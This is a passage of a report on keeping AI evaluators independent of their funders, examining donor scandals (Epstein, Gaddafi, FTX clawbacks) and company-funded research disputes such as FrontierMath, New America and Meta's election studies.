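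MIT had no rule on controversial donors. A gift policy committee had existed since 2007, but it met irregularly and never reviewed Epstein's gifts. It considered draft policies in 2012, 2013 and 2014 without agreeing on one. Braceras and colleagues therefore found no breach of policy but did find "collective and significant errors in judgment".

The 2012 draft might not have helped, because it would have required MIT to consider the risk to its reputation, and the three administrators did consider that risk when they decided to hide the gifts. A better rule would require an institution to consider whether it would still take the money if everyone knew about it, much as METR's staff imagine publishing the details of a conflict of interest.

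Epstein had no known stake in MIT researchers' findings, but he influenced who did the research. He introduced Bach to Ito, and the Media Lab hired Bach largely because Epstein subsidized the cost. Like the sponsor in Holman and Bruner's simulation, a donor can shape a field by influencing who works in it, even without caring about any particular result.

### Harvard and the London School of Economics

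Harvard stopped taking Epstein's money after his conviction. Lawrence Bacow, Harvard's president at the time of its inquiry, reported in a letter published by the university that it had received $9.1 million from Epstein between 1998 and 2008 and nothing afterwards. But Epstein kept extensive access to the university through 2018, according to Harvard Magazine's *Jeffrey Epstein’s Harvard ties detailed in official report* (2020). He also had an office there.

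Few people outside Harvard seem to have known about the refusal. At MIT, Ito cited Harvard's supposed acceptance of Epstein's money as a reason to keep the 2013 gift. That November, an acquaintance told him that Harvard would not let one of its professors take money from Epstein. Braceras and colleagues found no evidence that Ito told anyone at MIT about this.

Harvard's inquiry recommended clearer procedures for reviewing controversial gifts and better communication of decisions to refuse them, according to The Independent's *Epstein had office at Harvard University and visited after sex offender conviction*. Bacow had already required fundraisers in Harvard's separate schools to report to a central administrator. But better communication inside Harvard would not have helped MIT. AI safety organizations share many donors, so they could gain more than universities from telling one another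 whom they have refused, if their lawyers allowed it.

The London School of Economics (LSE), by contrast, did not know where its donor's money came from. Saif al-Islam Gaddafi, a son of Libya's ruler, earned a doctorate at the LSE, and a foundation he led then pledged £1.5 million to the school. The LSE had received £300,000 by March 2011, when the Libyan government was violently suppressing an uprising. The LSE's director, Howard Davies, resigned that month. The school's commercial arm also had a £2.2 million contract to train Libyan civil servants, according to the BBC's *LSE criticised for links with Gaddafi regime in Libya*.

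Harry Woolf, formerly the most senior judge in England and Wales, led an independent inquiry. The Independent reported his conclusion that the donation might have come from payments made to win Saif's favor. He also found that nobody had done the kind of background check a global company would do before working with a foreign partner. The Chronicle's *LSE slammed over Gaddafi ties* quotes his view that the gift could only feed suspicions that Saif had in effect bought his degree.

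Saif claimed that the oil company BP was funding part of the gift, which was untrue. The LSE could have exposed this by asking Peter Sutherland, who chaired both its governing council and BP. The Irish Times' *Sutherland should have been told of Gadafy claims* reports Woolf's finding that Sutherland should have heard about the claim, and that there was no evidence BP knew of the donation.

The council relied instead on David Held, an LSE professor who advised Saif. Woolf criticized the tone and content of the presentation Held gave at the meeting that finally approved the gift. The Independent's *Verdict on Gaddafi exposes roles of Blair, LSE and Oxford* reports that people who were there described Held as "quite emotionally connected to Saif". Like Ito at MIT, Held would benefit from the gift, liked the donor and controlled much of what the decision makers heard. An AI evaluator's policy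 could let the person who brings in a donor make the case for the gift, but have a second person check the facts and a third decide.

According to Taipei Times (2011), Woolf recommended an ethics code, a body to monitor postgraduate admissions and a new policy on donations, and the LSE accepted all his recommendations. At MIT, Ito resigned before the inquiry reported, and the university placed Lloyd on paid leave after it did. By February 2020, MIT was planning donor guidelines, committee reviews of gifts and $850,000 in donations to help survivors of sexual abuse, according to MIT Technology Review's *Epstein update* (2020).

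### What later documents revealed

Braceras and colleagues could search MIT's email system but had only limited access to private accounts, text messages and deleted emails. Records from Epstein's side became public years later, when the House Oversight Committee released about 20,000 pages from his estate in November 2025 and the Justice Department released a far larger collection in January 2026.

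The estate's emails included friendly exchanges between Epstein and Lawrence Summers, a former president of Harvard, that continued until July 2019. Summers resigned from OpenAI's board within days of the release. Harvard opened a new review of people at the university who appeared in the documents.

A rule about gifts would not have covered this correspondence, because a friendship can exist without a donation. Harvard's 2020 inquiry had already found that Epstein kept his access to the university for a decade after his last gift. To learn about such ties, an evaluator has to ask its board members and senior staff to declare personal and business relationships with donors, including former donors and those whose money it has refused.

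### Should good work take bad people's money?

Some of the people Ito consulted told him to accept Epstein's money, arguing that society is better off when money from bad sources pays for good work. On this view, refusing a gift leaves the donor with the money and hurts only the people the work would have helped. Nicholas Negroponte, a co-founder of the Media Lab, told Ito that he would take money from Silvio Berlusconi, the former Italian prime minister accused of paying for sex with underage girls, "so why not Jeff".

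Refusing a gift does more harm when little other money is available for the work. Epstein gave MIT $750,000 over five years after his conviction. MIT raised more than $600 million in donations in fiscal year 2019 alone, or about $750,000 every 11 hours. A small AI safety group with few other supporters could lose a whole project by refusing a gift of that size, so the argument for accepting is stronger there. But that argument leaves out effects beyond the work the gift pays for. At MIT, staff had to schedule meetings with a man they knew had abused girls, and abuse survivors at the university learned that it had been courting him as a donor.

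Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor and a friend of Ito, defended anonymous donations in a 2019 essay. He thought universities should refuse money from donors whose wealth comes from wrongdoing. If they accept money from criminals whose wealth has another source, he argued, they should at least keep the gifts anonymous so that the donors cannot use them to gain respectability. A convicted donor gets something valuable in return if a hospital names a wing after him, but very little if it keeps his name secret.

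Lessig did not think this justified MIT's decision. In *LESSIG v NYT (Archived)*, he objects to a New York Times article that presented him as a defender of the gifts, and repeats that taking Epstein's money was a mistake, "even if anonymous". The Harvard Crimson quotes him as reasoning that such gifts seldom stay secret and that exposure would hurt Epstein's victims and other women who have suffered abuse.

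Anonymity denies the donor a benefit only if the donor stays quiet, and MIT had no way to make Epstein do so. Anonymity also weakened scrutiny of MIT. The Media Lab's director of development wrote that "Jeffrey money" had to be anonymous, and entries in Ito's official calendar identified Epstein only by his initials, according to Philanthropy Daily. In January 2015, a Reuters reporter asked about MIT's ties to Epstein after his foundation had issued press releases claiming credit for gifts it had never made. The Media Lab denied the false claims but did not mention the gifts it had accepted. A public gift would probably have drawn objections in 2013, when MIT could have ended the matter by returning $100,000.

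A secret gift could also conflict with AEF-1's disclosure rule, because an AI evaluator cannot disclose its dependence on a donor it has agreed not to name.

### FTX's money and AI safety

Lessig's distinction matters because the money behind FTX's gifts came from the wrongdoing itself. FTX was a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, supported effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. He secretly used customers' deposits for other purposes, and a jury convicted him of fraud in 2023. The argument that a bad man's money is better spent on good work doesn't apply, because customers had a claim to the money.

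FTX started its Future Fund in February 2022 with plans to give at least $100 million, and perhaps $1 billion, in the first year. It had awarded $160 million by September, according to Fortune (2022). *How FTX’s Collapse Impacts AI* counts more than 70 AI organizations to which FTX or its founder had given or promised a total of over $530 million. Of that, $500 million was an investment in Anthropic, not a gift. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), the nonprofit where METR began, received $1.25 million. FTX also paid at least $6.5 million to the Center for AI Safety, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTX Moves to Subpoena AI Safety Group for Donation Information* (2023).

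FTX filed for bankruptcy on November 11, 2022, and the Future Fund's whole team resigned at about the same time. Groups that had been counting on further payments had to find other funding. The news organization ProPublica, for example, learned that the installments it expected from Bankman-Fried's family foundation in 2023 and 2024 were on hold.

### Why an innocent charity may have to repay

Charities also faced demands to return money they had received. When a company goes bankrupt, the managers of its estate can ask a court to reverse some of its earlier payments and recover the money for creditors, a process known as a clawback. The court can reverse a payment if the company intended to defraud its creditors, or if it was insolvent and received too little in return. A supplier who acted honestly and sold FTX computers at a fair price could keep the money, but a charity gives its donor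 nothing of equal value, so acting honestly does not protect it. *Thoughts on legal concerns surrounding the FTX situation* warned grantees in 2022 that they could face claims even if they had done nothing wrong.

A 1998 federal law protects many ordinary donations by people who later go bankrupt. It does not cover gifts from companies or from any donor who intended to defraud creditors, as commenters explain in response to Oliver Habryka, the head of Lightcone Infrastructure. Lightcone runs the discussion site LessWrong and received FTX money. Habryka calls this part of the law "kind of broken" and says judges who ruled against charities have asked for changes. One commenter replied that the charity had at least got some work done with the money, while the victims had received nothing. Stronger protection could also encourage a failing company to give away its creditors' money just before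 it collapsed.

### Who repaid FTX, and how much

Molly's *FTX Examiner Report* quotes the findings of an independent examiner appointed by the bankruptcy court. FTX's lawyers had a list of more than 1,200 charitable donations. They pursued the largest first and concluded that the smallest were not worth the cost of pursuing. By the time of the examiner's report, the estate had recovered about $70 million from more than 50 nonprofits without suing them.

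ARC had spent little of its $1.25 million grant when FTX collapsed. It announced in *Funding from FTX* (2022) that the money morally, if not legally, belonged to FTX's customers or creditors, and that it would set the money aside. By 2024, it had returned the grant, less legal and administrative costs. ARC called the decision easy because other supporters were willing to fill the gap, and acknowledged that it was harder for groups that had already spent their grants. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) separately recommended a grant of the same amount to ARC.

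Effective Ventures, then the legal home of 80,000 Hours, the Centre for Effective Altruism and other projects, repaid $26,786,503. Its announcement, *EV updates*, explains that this equaled everything its British and American charities had received from FTX in 2022. The money came either from FTX originally or from donors who knew it would pay for the settlement, so Effective Ventures could assure its other donors that their gifts would not go to FTX's creditors. Stanford University, where both of Bankman-Fried's parents taught law, agreed to return about $5.5 million, according to Pollard and Randles (2023). The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI) also returned all of its FTX funds.

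GiveWell, which recommends charities to donors, had already distributed a $1.5 million grant that originated with FTX. The estate proposed that GiveWell and the intermediary that had forwarded the grant each repay half, less costs. GiveWell paid $625,000 from its unrestricted funds in May 2024. The payment protected the recipient charities from facing claims themselves.

Lightcone had much less choice. Habryka says it had spent or committed nearly all its FTX money by the time the fraud came to light, and had run out of cash by early 2023. It asked Open Philanthropy for money to repay FTX's creditors, but Open Philanthropy declined. On the advice of several lawyers, Habryka left some of the estate's messages unanswered, which he now considers a mistake. FTX sued, and Lightcone settled for $1.7 million after spending a substantial sum on lawyers.

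*Process for returning FTX funds announced* advised charities that returned money voluntarily to get a written release from further claims, because without one they might have to pay twice. Charities that waited sometimes paid nothing. The deadline for new lawsuits passed in November 2024, and *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired* explains that grantees were probably safe unless the estate had already sued them or signed an agreement with them to extend the deadline.

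By then, the moral case for repayment had become less clear. In May 2024, most customers expected to receive about 118 percent of their claims, according to Fortune's *FTX customers will get their money back and more* (2024). Investors had bought many of those claims from customers for a few cents on the dollar, so some of the money charities returned may have gone to hedge funds instead of victims. ARC had said that it might reconsider if customers were repaid in full, but returned the money anyway. The bankruptcy was still in progress, and a charity that kept the money would have been relying on the estate to recover enough from everyone else.

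### Could donor checks have caught the fraud?

A web search was enough to find Epstein's conviction, and one question to Sutherland would have exposed the false claim about BP. But ordinary checks would probably not have uncovered the fraud at FTX. Bankman-Fried had no criminal record, and professional investors with far more to lose had also missed it. A law firm hired by Effective Ventures found no evidence that anyone there had known about the fraud. Effective Ventures did not publish the report, so outsiders cannot judge how thoroughly the firm examined warnings about Bankman-Fried that fell short of evidence of a crime.

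Checks could still have shown that the money was risky. Bankman-Fried's fortune depended heavily on FTX and its digital token, and fell by nearly 94 percent within days, according to Fortune (2022). A commenter responding to Habryka suggested that charities should have stronger legal protection for large gifts only if the corporate donor had passed a comprehensive audit. A charity could ask for such an audit before accepting a large gift.

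The payer's name could also have prompted questions. FTX had put up a deposit for a property purchase connected with Lightcone, and when the escrow company tried to return it, it had to contact a company called North Dimension. Prosecutors later said North Dimension was a shell company that had taken in FTX customers' deposits. A charity that asked why an unfamiliar company was paying might have received a false but plausible answer. Even so, an unexplained payer, a fortune tied to one volatile business and the lack of a reliable audit would have been good reasons to spend the money slowly.

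### Rules that would have limited the damage

Checks on donors will miss some frauds, so a policy also has to limit the damage when they do. Suppose a nonprofit has $3 million a year in other income and receives a $2 million grant in January. Ten months later the donor goes bankrupt, and the estate demands all the money back. The table shows how much the nonprofit would have to find from other sources under different rules.

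| Rule | Grant accepted | Unspent after ten months | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, and the grant is spent within ten months | $2 million | $0 | $2 million |
| Spend the grant evenly over two years | $2 million | $1.17 million | $0.83 million |
| Cap each donor at 20 percent of income | $750,000 | $0 | $750,000 |
| Cap the donor and spend over two years | $750,000 | $440,000 | $310,000 |

A reserve of $750,000, equal to three months of other income, would cover the shortfall in either of the last two rows. It has to come from other donors, because the estate may demand everything the bankrupt donor gave.

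Each rule has drawbacks. The cap means turning away $1.25 million, and slower spending postpones work that may be urgent and can mean repaying more. Lightcone, which had spent its grants on the work they were meant to support, repaid only part of the money, whereas ARC repaid nearly everything. But Lightcone also went through a lawsuit and ran out of cash, and a group with less support might have closed. Caps are hardest to apply in a field that depends on a few foundations, because an organization that turns away part of a large gift may have nobody else to ask.

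After the collapse, Effective Ventures adopted stricter donor checks, expanded its legal staff and began to turn its projects into independent organizations. While the projects shared a legal structure, an FTX grant to one could put the others at risk. An evaluator that shares a legal structure with other projects, as METR once did with ARC's research, could be liable for a gift it had no part in accepting. Its policy should cover the money its host accepts and give it a say before the host takes a large gift.

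## When a technology company funds research about itself

A technology company that pays for research about its own products has a stake in the findings, unlike Epstein at MIT, and it may also own the data the researchers need. In four disputes between 2017 and 2025, critics argued about who owned the data, who knew about the money, which findings came out first and why critical researchers lost their jobs. They seldom accused anyone of publishing a false result.

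### FrontierMath

In November 2024, Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath, a benchmark (a standard test for AI models) made up of very hard mathematics problems. More than 60 mathematicians wrote new problems for it so that the answers would not be in any model's training data. On December 20, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved 25.2 percent of the problems; no earlier model had solved more than 2 percent. The same day, OpenAI's support for the benchmark became public in an acknowledgment added to Epoch AI's paper, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*.

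The money was payment for a commission, not a gift. After mathematicians and others complained, Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* set out the main terms:

- OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and owned them.
- OpenAI could see the problems and their solutions, except for the solutions to 50 problems that Epoch AI was still preparing.
- Epoch AI could test any company's models on the problems and publish the scores.
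- Epoch AI could not share the problems and answers with anyone else without OpenAI's written permission.
- Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to reveal its involvement publicly.

Epoch AI asked for that permission before it announced the benchmark, but received it only shortly before the o3 announcement. Until then, readers could not know that the benchmark had been paid for by a company whose models would be tested on it.

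Many of the mathematicians did not know either. Meyer (2025) reports in *'Manipulative and disgraceful': OpenAI's critics seize on math benchmarking scandal* that Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch AI's associate director, apologized and said the contract had prevented earlier disclosure. In a fuller account, Epoch AI said the agreement had always allowed it to tell contributors that an AI company was sponsoring the work, but that it had not done so systematically. The contract therefore explains why Epoch AI did not publicly name OpenAI, but not why it left many contributors unaware that any AI company was involved. Some of them might have been willing to help a nonprofit measure AI progress but not to write problems for an AI company.

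OpenAI made only a verbal promise not to train its models on the FrontierMath problems. Even without training on a test, a company that can run it at any time can try several versions of a model and keep the one that scores best. Nat McAleese, an OpenAI researcher, wrote that the company had not used FrontierMath to guide the development of o3. Outsiders could not verify this. A written promise would have been easier to enforce, but just as hard to verify.

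The 50 withheld solutions were meant as a check. If a model did much worse on those problems than on the rest, its score on the rest would be suspect. Besiroglu's apology described this holdout set as if it already existed, but Epoch AI had not finished it. Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, said he believed OpenAI's score but that Epoch AI could not vouch for it before testing o3 on the holdout set. OpenAI had therefore announced a record on a test it owned before anyone independent could confirm the result.

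Even a finished holdout set of 50 problems can detect only large distortions. By the standard formula for sampling error, a model that can solve 25 percent of such problems will usually score between about 13 and 37 percent on a set of 50. The set could easily distinguish a true rate of 25 percent from one of 2 percent, but not from one of 20 percent. OpenAI would also receive the 50 questions, so it could in principle pay mathematicians to solve them.

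Epoch AI promised to tell all future contributors about industry funding and data access before they took part, and to disclose both publicly without waiting for complaints. Its public list of donors and clients partly fulfills the second promise, although the list may omit small engagements. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether Epoch AI has kept the first promise, because it concerns private messages to contributors. Epoch AI could let them check by publishing the notice that each contributor receives.

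When Epoch AI made these promises, it had already accepted another commission from OpenAI for even harder problems. It had future income to protect, the kind of dependence DeAngelo described in auditors.

### New America and Google

Google gave money to New America, a Washington think tank, without tying it to any particular piece of research. Google and the family foundation of Eric Schmidt, then executive chairman of Google's parent company, had given the think tank $21 million over the years, according to The Intercept (2017). Schmidt had also chaired New America's board. Barry Lynn ran the think tank's Open Markets program, which studied monopolies and often criticized Google.

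In June 2017, the European Union fined Google $2.7 billion for breaking competition law, and Lynn posted a short statement applauding the decision. The statement disappeared from New America's website and returned a few hours later. The New York Times reported that Schmidt told New America's chief executive, Anne-Marie Slaughter, that he was displeased. Within days, Slaughter told Lynn that Open Markets would have to leave. She fired him on August 30, the day the Times published the story.

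Lynn blamed Google for his team's removal, while Slaughter blamed Lynn's behavior toward colleagues. In a statement from New America (2017), she called the implication that Google had lobbied for the removal "absolutely false". Axios' *Researcher parts ways with Google-funded think tank* (2017) quotes Sarah Miller, a member of Lynn's team, as saying Slaughter had told Lynn that Schmidt had threatened to withdraw his funding from the whole institution. Google denied any threat and said that its funding for 2017 had not changed. Unchanged funding doesn't settle whether there was a threat, because a donor who had made one would have had no reason to carry it out once the team was leaving.

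Slaughter's emails show that she weighed a program's public work against a donor's goodwill a year before Lynn's dismissal, though they don't establish what caused it. In 2016, Lynn organized a conference on corporate concentration at which Senator Elizabeth Warren was due to speak. *Has the New America Foundation Lost its Way?* (Cohen, 2018) reports that Slaughter told him to think about how he was "imperiling funding for others" and mentioned that New America was trying to expand its relationship with Google.

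Slaughter also defended warning donors. In an essay excerpted in Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, she explains that Lynn's statement was taken down because it had been posted before she finished reviewing it. She had wanted to send it to Google first, which she considered a minimum courtesy to a funder. A warning gives the funder a chance to object before publication, though it does not itself change the text. Staff who know about the warning may also soften their work in advance.

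New America had no endowment, and going into 2017 it privately expected its net assets to fall by $11 million. Companies supplied only 12 percent of its revenue in 2016, so a cap on corporate money at the levels common in auditing would have required little change. Such a cap can also exclude gifts from a family foundation like Schmidt's.

The board hired a consultant, who interviewed nearly 40 people connected with New America. Most were confident in its intellectual independence and did not think donor pressure had caused Lynn's departure. The interviews are useful evidence of how they saw the episode, but few of them could have known what Schmidt and Slaughter had said to each other.

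New America then began publishing the amount and purpose of each donor's support, set up a committee on reputation and risk, and made its editorial independence clearer to donors. It decided against a policy on advance warnings, the practice at the center of the dispute.

New America's *Gift Guidelines* now reserve all decisions about personnel, budgets and editorial content to New America and rule out funders' control over research. But *How funder pressures can torpedo the credibility of research* (Bruckner, 2017) quotes a spokesperson who denied, in nearly the same words, that funders had such control when the story broke. The clause on personnel would not have protected Lynn, because New America's own chief executive fired him.

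### The 2020 Facebook and Instagram studies

Meta set up its research on the 2020 American election with far more safeguards. Its researchers worked with outside academics on experiments in which some people stopped using Facebook or Instagram and others saw a different feed. Meta paid for the study, but the academics took no money from the company. They controlled the design, the analysis and the wording of the papers, and they registered their plans in advance. Meta's executives were not supposed to see the results of the first papers until a few weeks before publication.

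Michael Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, joined the project as an independent observer in June 2020 and attended more than 500 hours of meetings. He concluded in *Science* in 2023 that the studies were rigorous and trustworthy, but that the project should not be a model for others because it had only "independence by permission". He explains this in *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*, an interview with Hendrix (2023).

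Meta kept the raw data, so the academics could not explore it on their own computers. They could check code and watch over a shared screen as Meta's researchers ran an analysis. Outside researchers often get direct access by becoming temporary employees of the company. These academics refused, and so gave up that access, because they wanted no financial tie that might compromise their independence.

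Meta could also block work on privacy or legal grounds, and it would not let the academics invent new features to test. They could compare the usual feed with a chronological one, for example, but could not design a feed that might reduce polarization. The project could therefore study whether certain existing features caused harm, but not whether Meta could build something better.

The order of the papers also mattered. Meta's researchers recommended finishing the experiments first and expected them to show the smallest effects. The first four papers reported that changing the feed had not shifted political attitudes, and many headlines treated this as good news for Facebook. Wagner notes that the order could have an innocent explanation, since the experiments were the quickest to analyze. At least one later paper, *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, also found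 no detectable effects, so the early papers were not the only ones with results that suited Meta.

Wagner could not tell whether Meta's researchers withheld information. Former employees told him the researchers would answer a precise question truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer anything. Meta refused one academic team's request for data on who followed whom. After *Science* had accepted the paper, a Meta researcher said such data could have been provided, then explained that another team was using a different kind. This might have been concealment or a misunderstanding. According to Columbia Journalism Review, Wagner and several of the academics said Meta had supplied virtually all the data they requested and had not tried to influence the research.

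The academics controlled the wording of their own papers, but not of Meta's statements about them. Nick Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs, said the studies added to evidence that the platforms' key features do not alone cause harmful polarization. *Science* objected to this interpretation, and Wagner agreed that it went beyond the findings. Few serious researchers had claimed that social media was the only cause, and an experiment lasting about three months around a heated election was unlikely to find much change. Meta had wanted to release Clegg's statement before the papers appeared, but held it back when the lead academics protested.

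In 2024, researchers outside the project raised a different problem with the feed experiment. Meta had temporarily changed how it ranked posts around the election, partly to limit misinformation, so the experiment's "usual" feed differed from the one people saw at other times. If the temporary feed was less harmful, the experiment would understate the effect of the normal one. Control over the study's design could not have prevented this, because Meta still ran the platform.

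The rule that kept results from Meta's executives also weakened over time. The papers took so long that the academics wanted to present unpublished findings at conferences. The project allowed this after a privacy review by Meta, and in return let Meta's researchers share findings inside the company.

### Joan Donovan, Harvard and Meta-linked money

Joan Donovan, a prominent misinformation researcher, led a project at the Harvard Kennedy School with a staff of more than 20. In October 2021, she began work on a public archive of internal Facebook documents leaked by Frances Haugen, a former employee. That December, the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, the philanthropy of Meta's founder Mark Zuckerberg and his wife Priscilla Chan, pledged $500 million to Harvard for an AI center. In August 2022, the Kennedy School's dean, Douglas Elmendorf, told Donovan that he was closing her project, and it ended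 a year later.

Whistleblower Aid's *Disclosure of Evidence of Meta (formerly Facebook) influencing Harvard University's Kennedy School* (2023), a complaint by Donovan's lawyers, alleges that the school turned against her to protect donors linked to Meta. By her account, Elmendorf froze her hiring and fundraising and told her that she did not have academic freedom. The complaint also points out that Elmendorf had advised Sheryl Sandberg, later Facebook's chief operating officer, when she was an undergraduate, and that they had stayed friends. Sandberg gave the Kennedy School more than $5 million between 2012 and 2018, according to Semafor's *Inside Harvard's misinformation meltdown* (2023).

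Harvard denied that donors had interfered. The Kennedy School received none of the $500 million, and it said a faculty member must lead every research project. Donovan was on the staff but not the faculty, and the school said it had looked for a professor to take over but found none. She replied that nobody had told her of the rule when she was hired and that Harvard routinely made exceptions to it. The Chan Zuckerberg Initiative also denied any involvement.

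Some evidence counts against Donovan's account. The archive opened to the public, although she considered it less ambitious than she had planned. Latanya Sweeney, the professor in charge of the archive, told Montgomery that Meta had no influence over it (*Misinformation Expert Joan Donovan Calls for Investigation Into HKS*, 2023). Shortly before the launch, Sweeney's team let Meta suggest redactions for privacy and security, but the team decided which to accept. According to the encyclopedia article *Joan Donovan*, *The Chronicle of Higher Education* published an investigation in 2024 of Donovan's account of her departure, titled "The Distortions of Joan Donovan".

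The timing is suggestive but weak evidence, because a university as large as Harvard receives major gifts so often that one is likely to fall near almost any controversial decision. Semafor found no clear evidence linking Donovan's removal to the archive, but it obtained an email in which Elmendorf referred to his earlier decision "about not raising the profile of your projects". The rule about faculty leadership does not explain that decision, though Elmendorf might have had reasons unrelated to donors, such as the political controversy around Donovan's work.

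According to Columbia Journalism Review, Donovan argued that it made no difference whether Meta pressed Elmendorf or he anticipated what donors would want, because her project closed either way. The result for her was the same, but the two cases would need different remedies, because a ban on contact between donors and managers could stop direct pressure but not a dean's guess about what donors would like.

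Her lawyers asked Harvard, the federal education department and the Massachusetts attorney general to investigate. Harvard confirmed that its president had received the complaint but announced no change to its rules in response.

### What cases can establish

Case reports are good evidence that something can happen. Epoch AI's own account shows that a sponsor's contract can delay disclosure until the sponsor announces a record score. Slaughter's emails show that the head of a research organization can weigh a critic's work against a donor's goodwill. Statistics on sponsored research rarely reveal such details.

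Cases are much weaker evidence of why a particular person acted. Slaughter may have been both tired of Lynn and worried about Google, and nobody can observe what she would have done if Google had given nothing. The Harvard dispute has the same problem, and fewer documents are available.

Published cases also cannot show how often company funding causes trouble. Four known failures would be a rate of 10 percent among 40 company-funded projects but 0.1 percent among 4,000. Nobody has a full list of the projects, and counts of researchers with company ties do not record which ties caused harm. Bruckner observes that journalists look for lapses in integrity, so the published cases overrepresent failures among the projects that reporters examine. But many failures stay hidden. New America's severance packages, for example, included agreements not to disclose or disparage, according to Cohen.

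Wagner's account avoids part of this problem because he began observing before anyone knew the results or had a scandal to investigate. Funders could place similar observers in a random sample of company-funded projects, which would begin to give a rate.

### Who controlled what

The table compares the four arrangements by who controlled each part of the work.

| Part of the work | FrontierMath | New America | 2020 election studies | Harvard |
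|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question | OpenAI commissioned the test, and Epoch AI developed it | Lynn's team chose its topics | Academics chose, within limits set by Meta | Donovan led the project, but faculty had the final say |
| Data | OpenAI owned the problems | Lynn's statement needed no data from Google | Meta kept the raw data | Harvard held leaked documents |
| Timing | OpenAI decided when Epoch AI could name it | Slaughter wanted to warn Google first | Meta guided the order of the papers | The dean set the project's end date |
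| Publication | Epoch AI could publish scores but not share the problems | New America removed the statement, then restored it | Academics controlled the wording, and Meta could object on privacy or legal grounds | Harvard decided on redactions that Meta suggested |
| Staff | OpenAI had no known role | New America's chief executive fired Lynn | Universities employed the academics | The dean closed the project |

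Better terms could have removed some of the explicit powers that OpenAI and Meta had over the work they funded. Epoch AI could have insisted on naming its sponsor from the first day, finishing the holdout set before OpenAI announced any score, and putting in writing the limits on OpenAI's use of the problems. The academics could have asked Meta to give written reasons whenever it refused to share data and to report any change to the platform during the experiments.

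No known contract gave Google or the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative a say over Lynn's or Donovan's work. In both disputes, the person who decided the researcher's future also had to keep donors happy. Better grant terms would not have changed that. An AI evaluator could require a board committee with no ties to a donor to approve any decision to dismiss a researcher whose work concerns that donor or to close a project that does. Managers would have to give the committee their reasons before acting.

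Such a rule would also help a manager with a legitimate complaint. If Slaughter had reported her concerns about Lynn's conduct in writing to an independent committee before the European Union fined Google, her explanation would have been easier to believe. But a weak researcher could gain some protection by criticizing a donor, so the committee would need to judge the quality of the work as well as the manager's motives.

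## Funds, levies and rules that separate researchers from their payers

A board committee can protect a researcher from a manager who has to please donors, but the committee still belongs to an organization that needs the donors' money. Some industries instead fund research through a separate body that chooses the researchers. Car makers, tobacco companies and gambling companies have all done this, with very different results.

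### A research institute with two opposed payers

In 1977, Congress required vehicle makers to test whether their emissions harmed people's health. The companies had a poor relationship with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), and each side used research against the other. Greenbaum (2022), in *Gaining Sponsor Support, While Maintaining Scientific Independence*, calls this "dueling, defensive science". In 1980, the EPA and the companies founded the Health Effects Institute to produce research that both could trust. Dan Greenbaum was the institute's president when he wrote the paper.

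The EPA and the vehicle makers each typically supply half of the institute's core funding, and they must agree on who sits on its board. Without needing the sponsors' approval, the board appoints a Research Committee, which selects studies by open competition, and a separate Review Committee, which examines the results. The institute publishes every study, whatever the results, with the Review Committee's commentary. Sponsors can suggest priorities for each five-year plan but cannot choose the researchers, so they cannot favor lenient methods the way drug companies did with heart drugs.

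The institute also takes no positions on policy. Its board worried that if it did, readers would suspect that later findings were meant to support those positions.

### The Six Cities reanalysis

In 1993, Harvard researchers who had followed 8,111 adults in six American cities for 14 to 16 years reported that death rates were 26 percent higher in the most polluted city than in the least polluted. The EPA relied partly on this study in 1997 when it set its first limits on fine particles, and industries that faced large costs attacked the research. Harvard School of Public Health's *Prevailing winds* (2012) describes how an industry-backed group employed protesters in white lab coats, who carried signs that read "Harvard, release the data!"

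Harvard refused to release the data because it had promised the participants confidentiality. As a compromise, it gave the data to the Health Effects Institute. The American Cancer Society did the same with data from a study of 552,138 adults that had reached a similar conclusion.

For its *Reanalysis of the Harvard Six Cities Study* (2000), the Health Effects Institute divided the work among separate groups. The institute's board appointed an expert panel, which held a competition and chose a team led by Daniel Krewski at the University of Ottawa. An advisory board of scientists and interested groups suggested questions at the start, and a different panel reviewed the results. The report also includes the original researchers' comments.

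Krewski's team audited a sample of the original records and repeated the calculations. For the Harvard study, it found a 28 percent difference in death rates, compared with the original 26 percent. For the Cancer Society study, it found 18 percent, compared with 17 percent. The team then tested other assumptions. The link between particles and deaths weakened when the team accounted for sulfur dioxide or for the similarity of neighboring cities. In the Six Cities data, the link weakened substantially when the team allowed for the general decline in pollution during the study, but it remained statistically significant.

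The vehicle makers paid half of the institute's core costs, and it still confirmed findings that supported expensive regulation. This is good evidence that the manufacturers did not control it. But the EPA paid the other half and had already based a rule on those findings, so either result would have disappointed one sponsor. The case cannot show how the institute would behave if both sponsors wanted the same answer. That could easily happen in AI, where a government eager for its companies to lead the world may welcome a reassuring evaluation as much as the companies do.

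The reanalysis did not settle the dispute as fully as its supporters had hoped. John Graham, a Harvard professor who had criticized the EPA's rule making, applauded the decision to give the institute the data, but 15 years later he still wanted the data made public. In 2013, the House science committee subpoenaed the data, as Physics Today's *Congressional committee subpoenas EPA for pollution study data* (2013) reported. The institute had settled whether Harvard's calculations were right, but some critics also objected to rules based on data they could not inspect. AI evaluators who keep their test prompts private should expect the same objection, even if a trusted third party has checked their work.

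The balance between the two payers has also become less secure. According to the Health Effects Institute's *Annual Report 2025* (2025), EPA grants for its air pollution program fell from $4.3 million to $2.2 million in the year to June 2025, while industry contributions stayed at about $5.3 million. The EPA's share of this funding dropped from 45 to 30 percent, not counting another $5.1 million it paid for energy research. Some of the drop may reflect the gap between one five-year grant and the next, but the new grant is also smaller. HigherGov, a database of government awards, lists $15 million for 2025 to 2030, compared with the $25 million for 2015 to 2020 in EPA's *Partnership with the Health Effects Institute* (2019). If government funding falls, such an institute can become dependent on industry even if its rules stay the same.

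### Why tobacco's intermediaries failed

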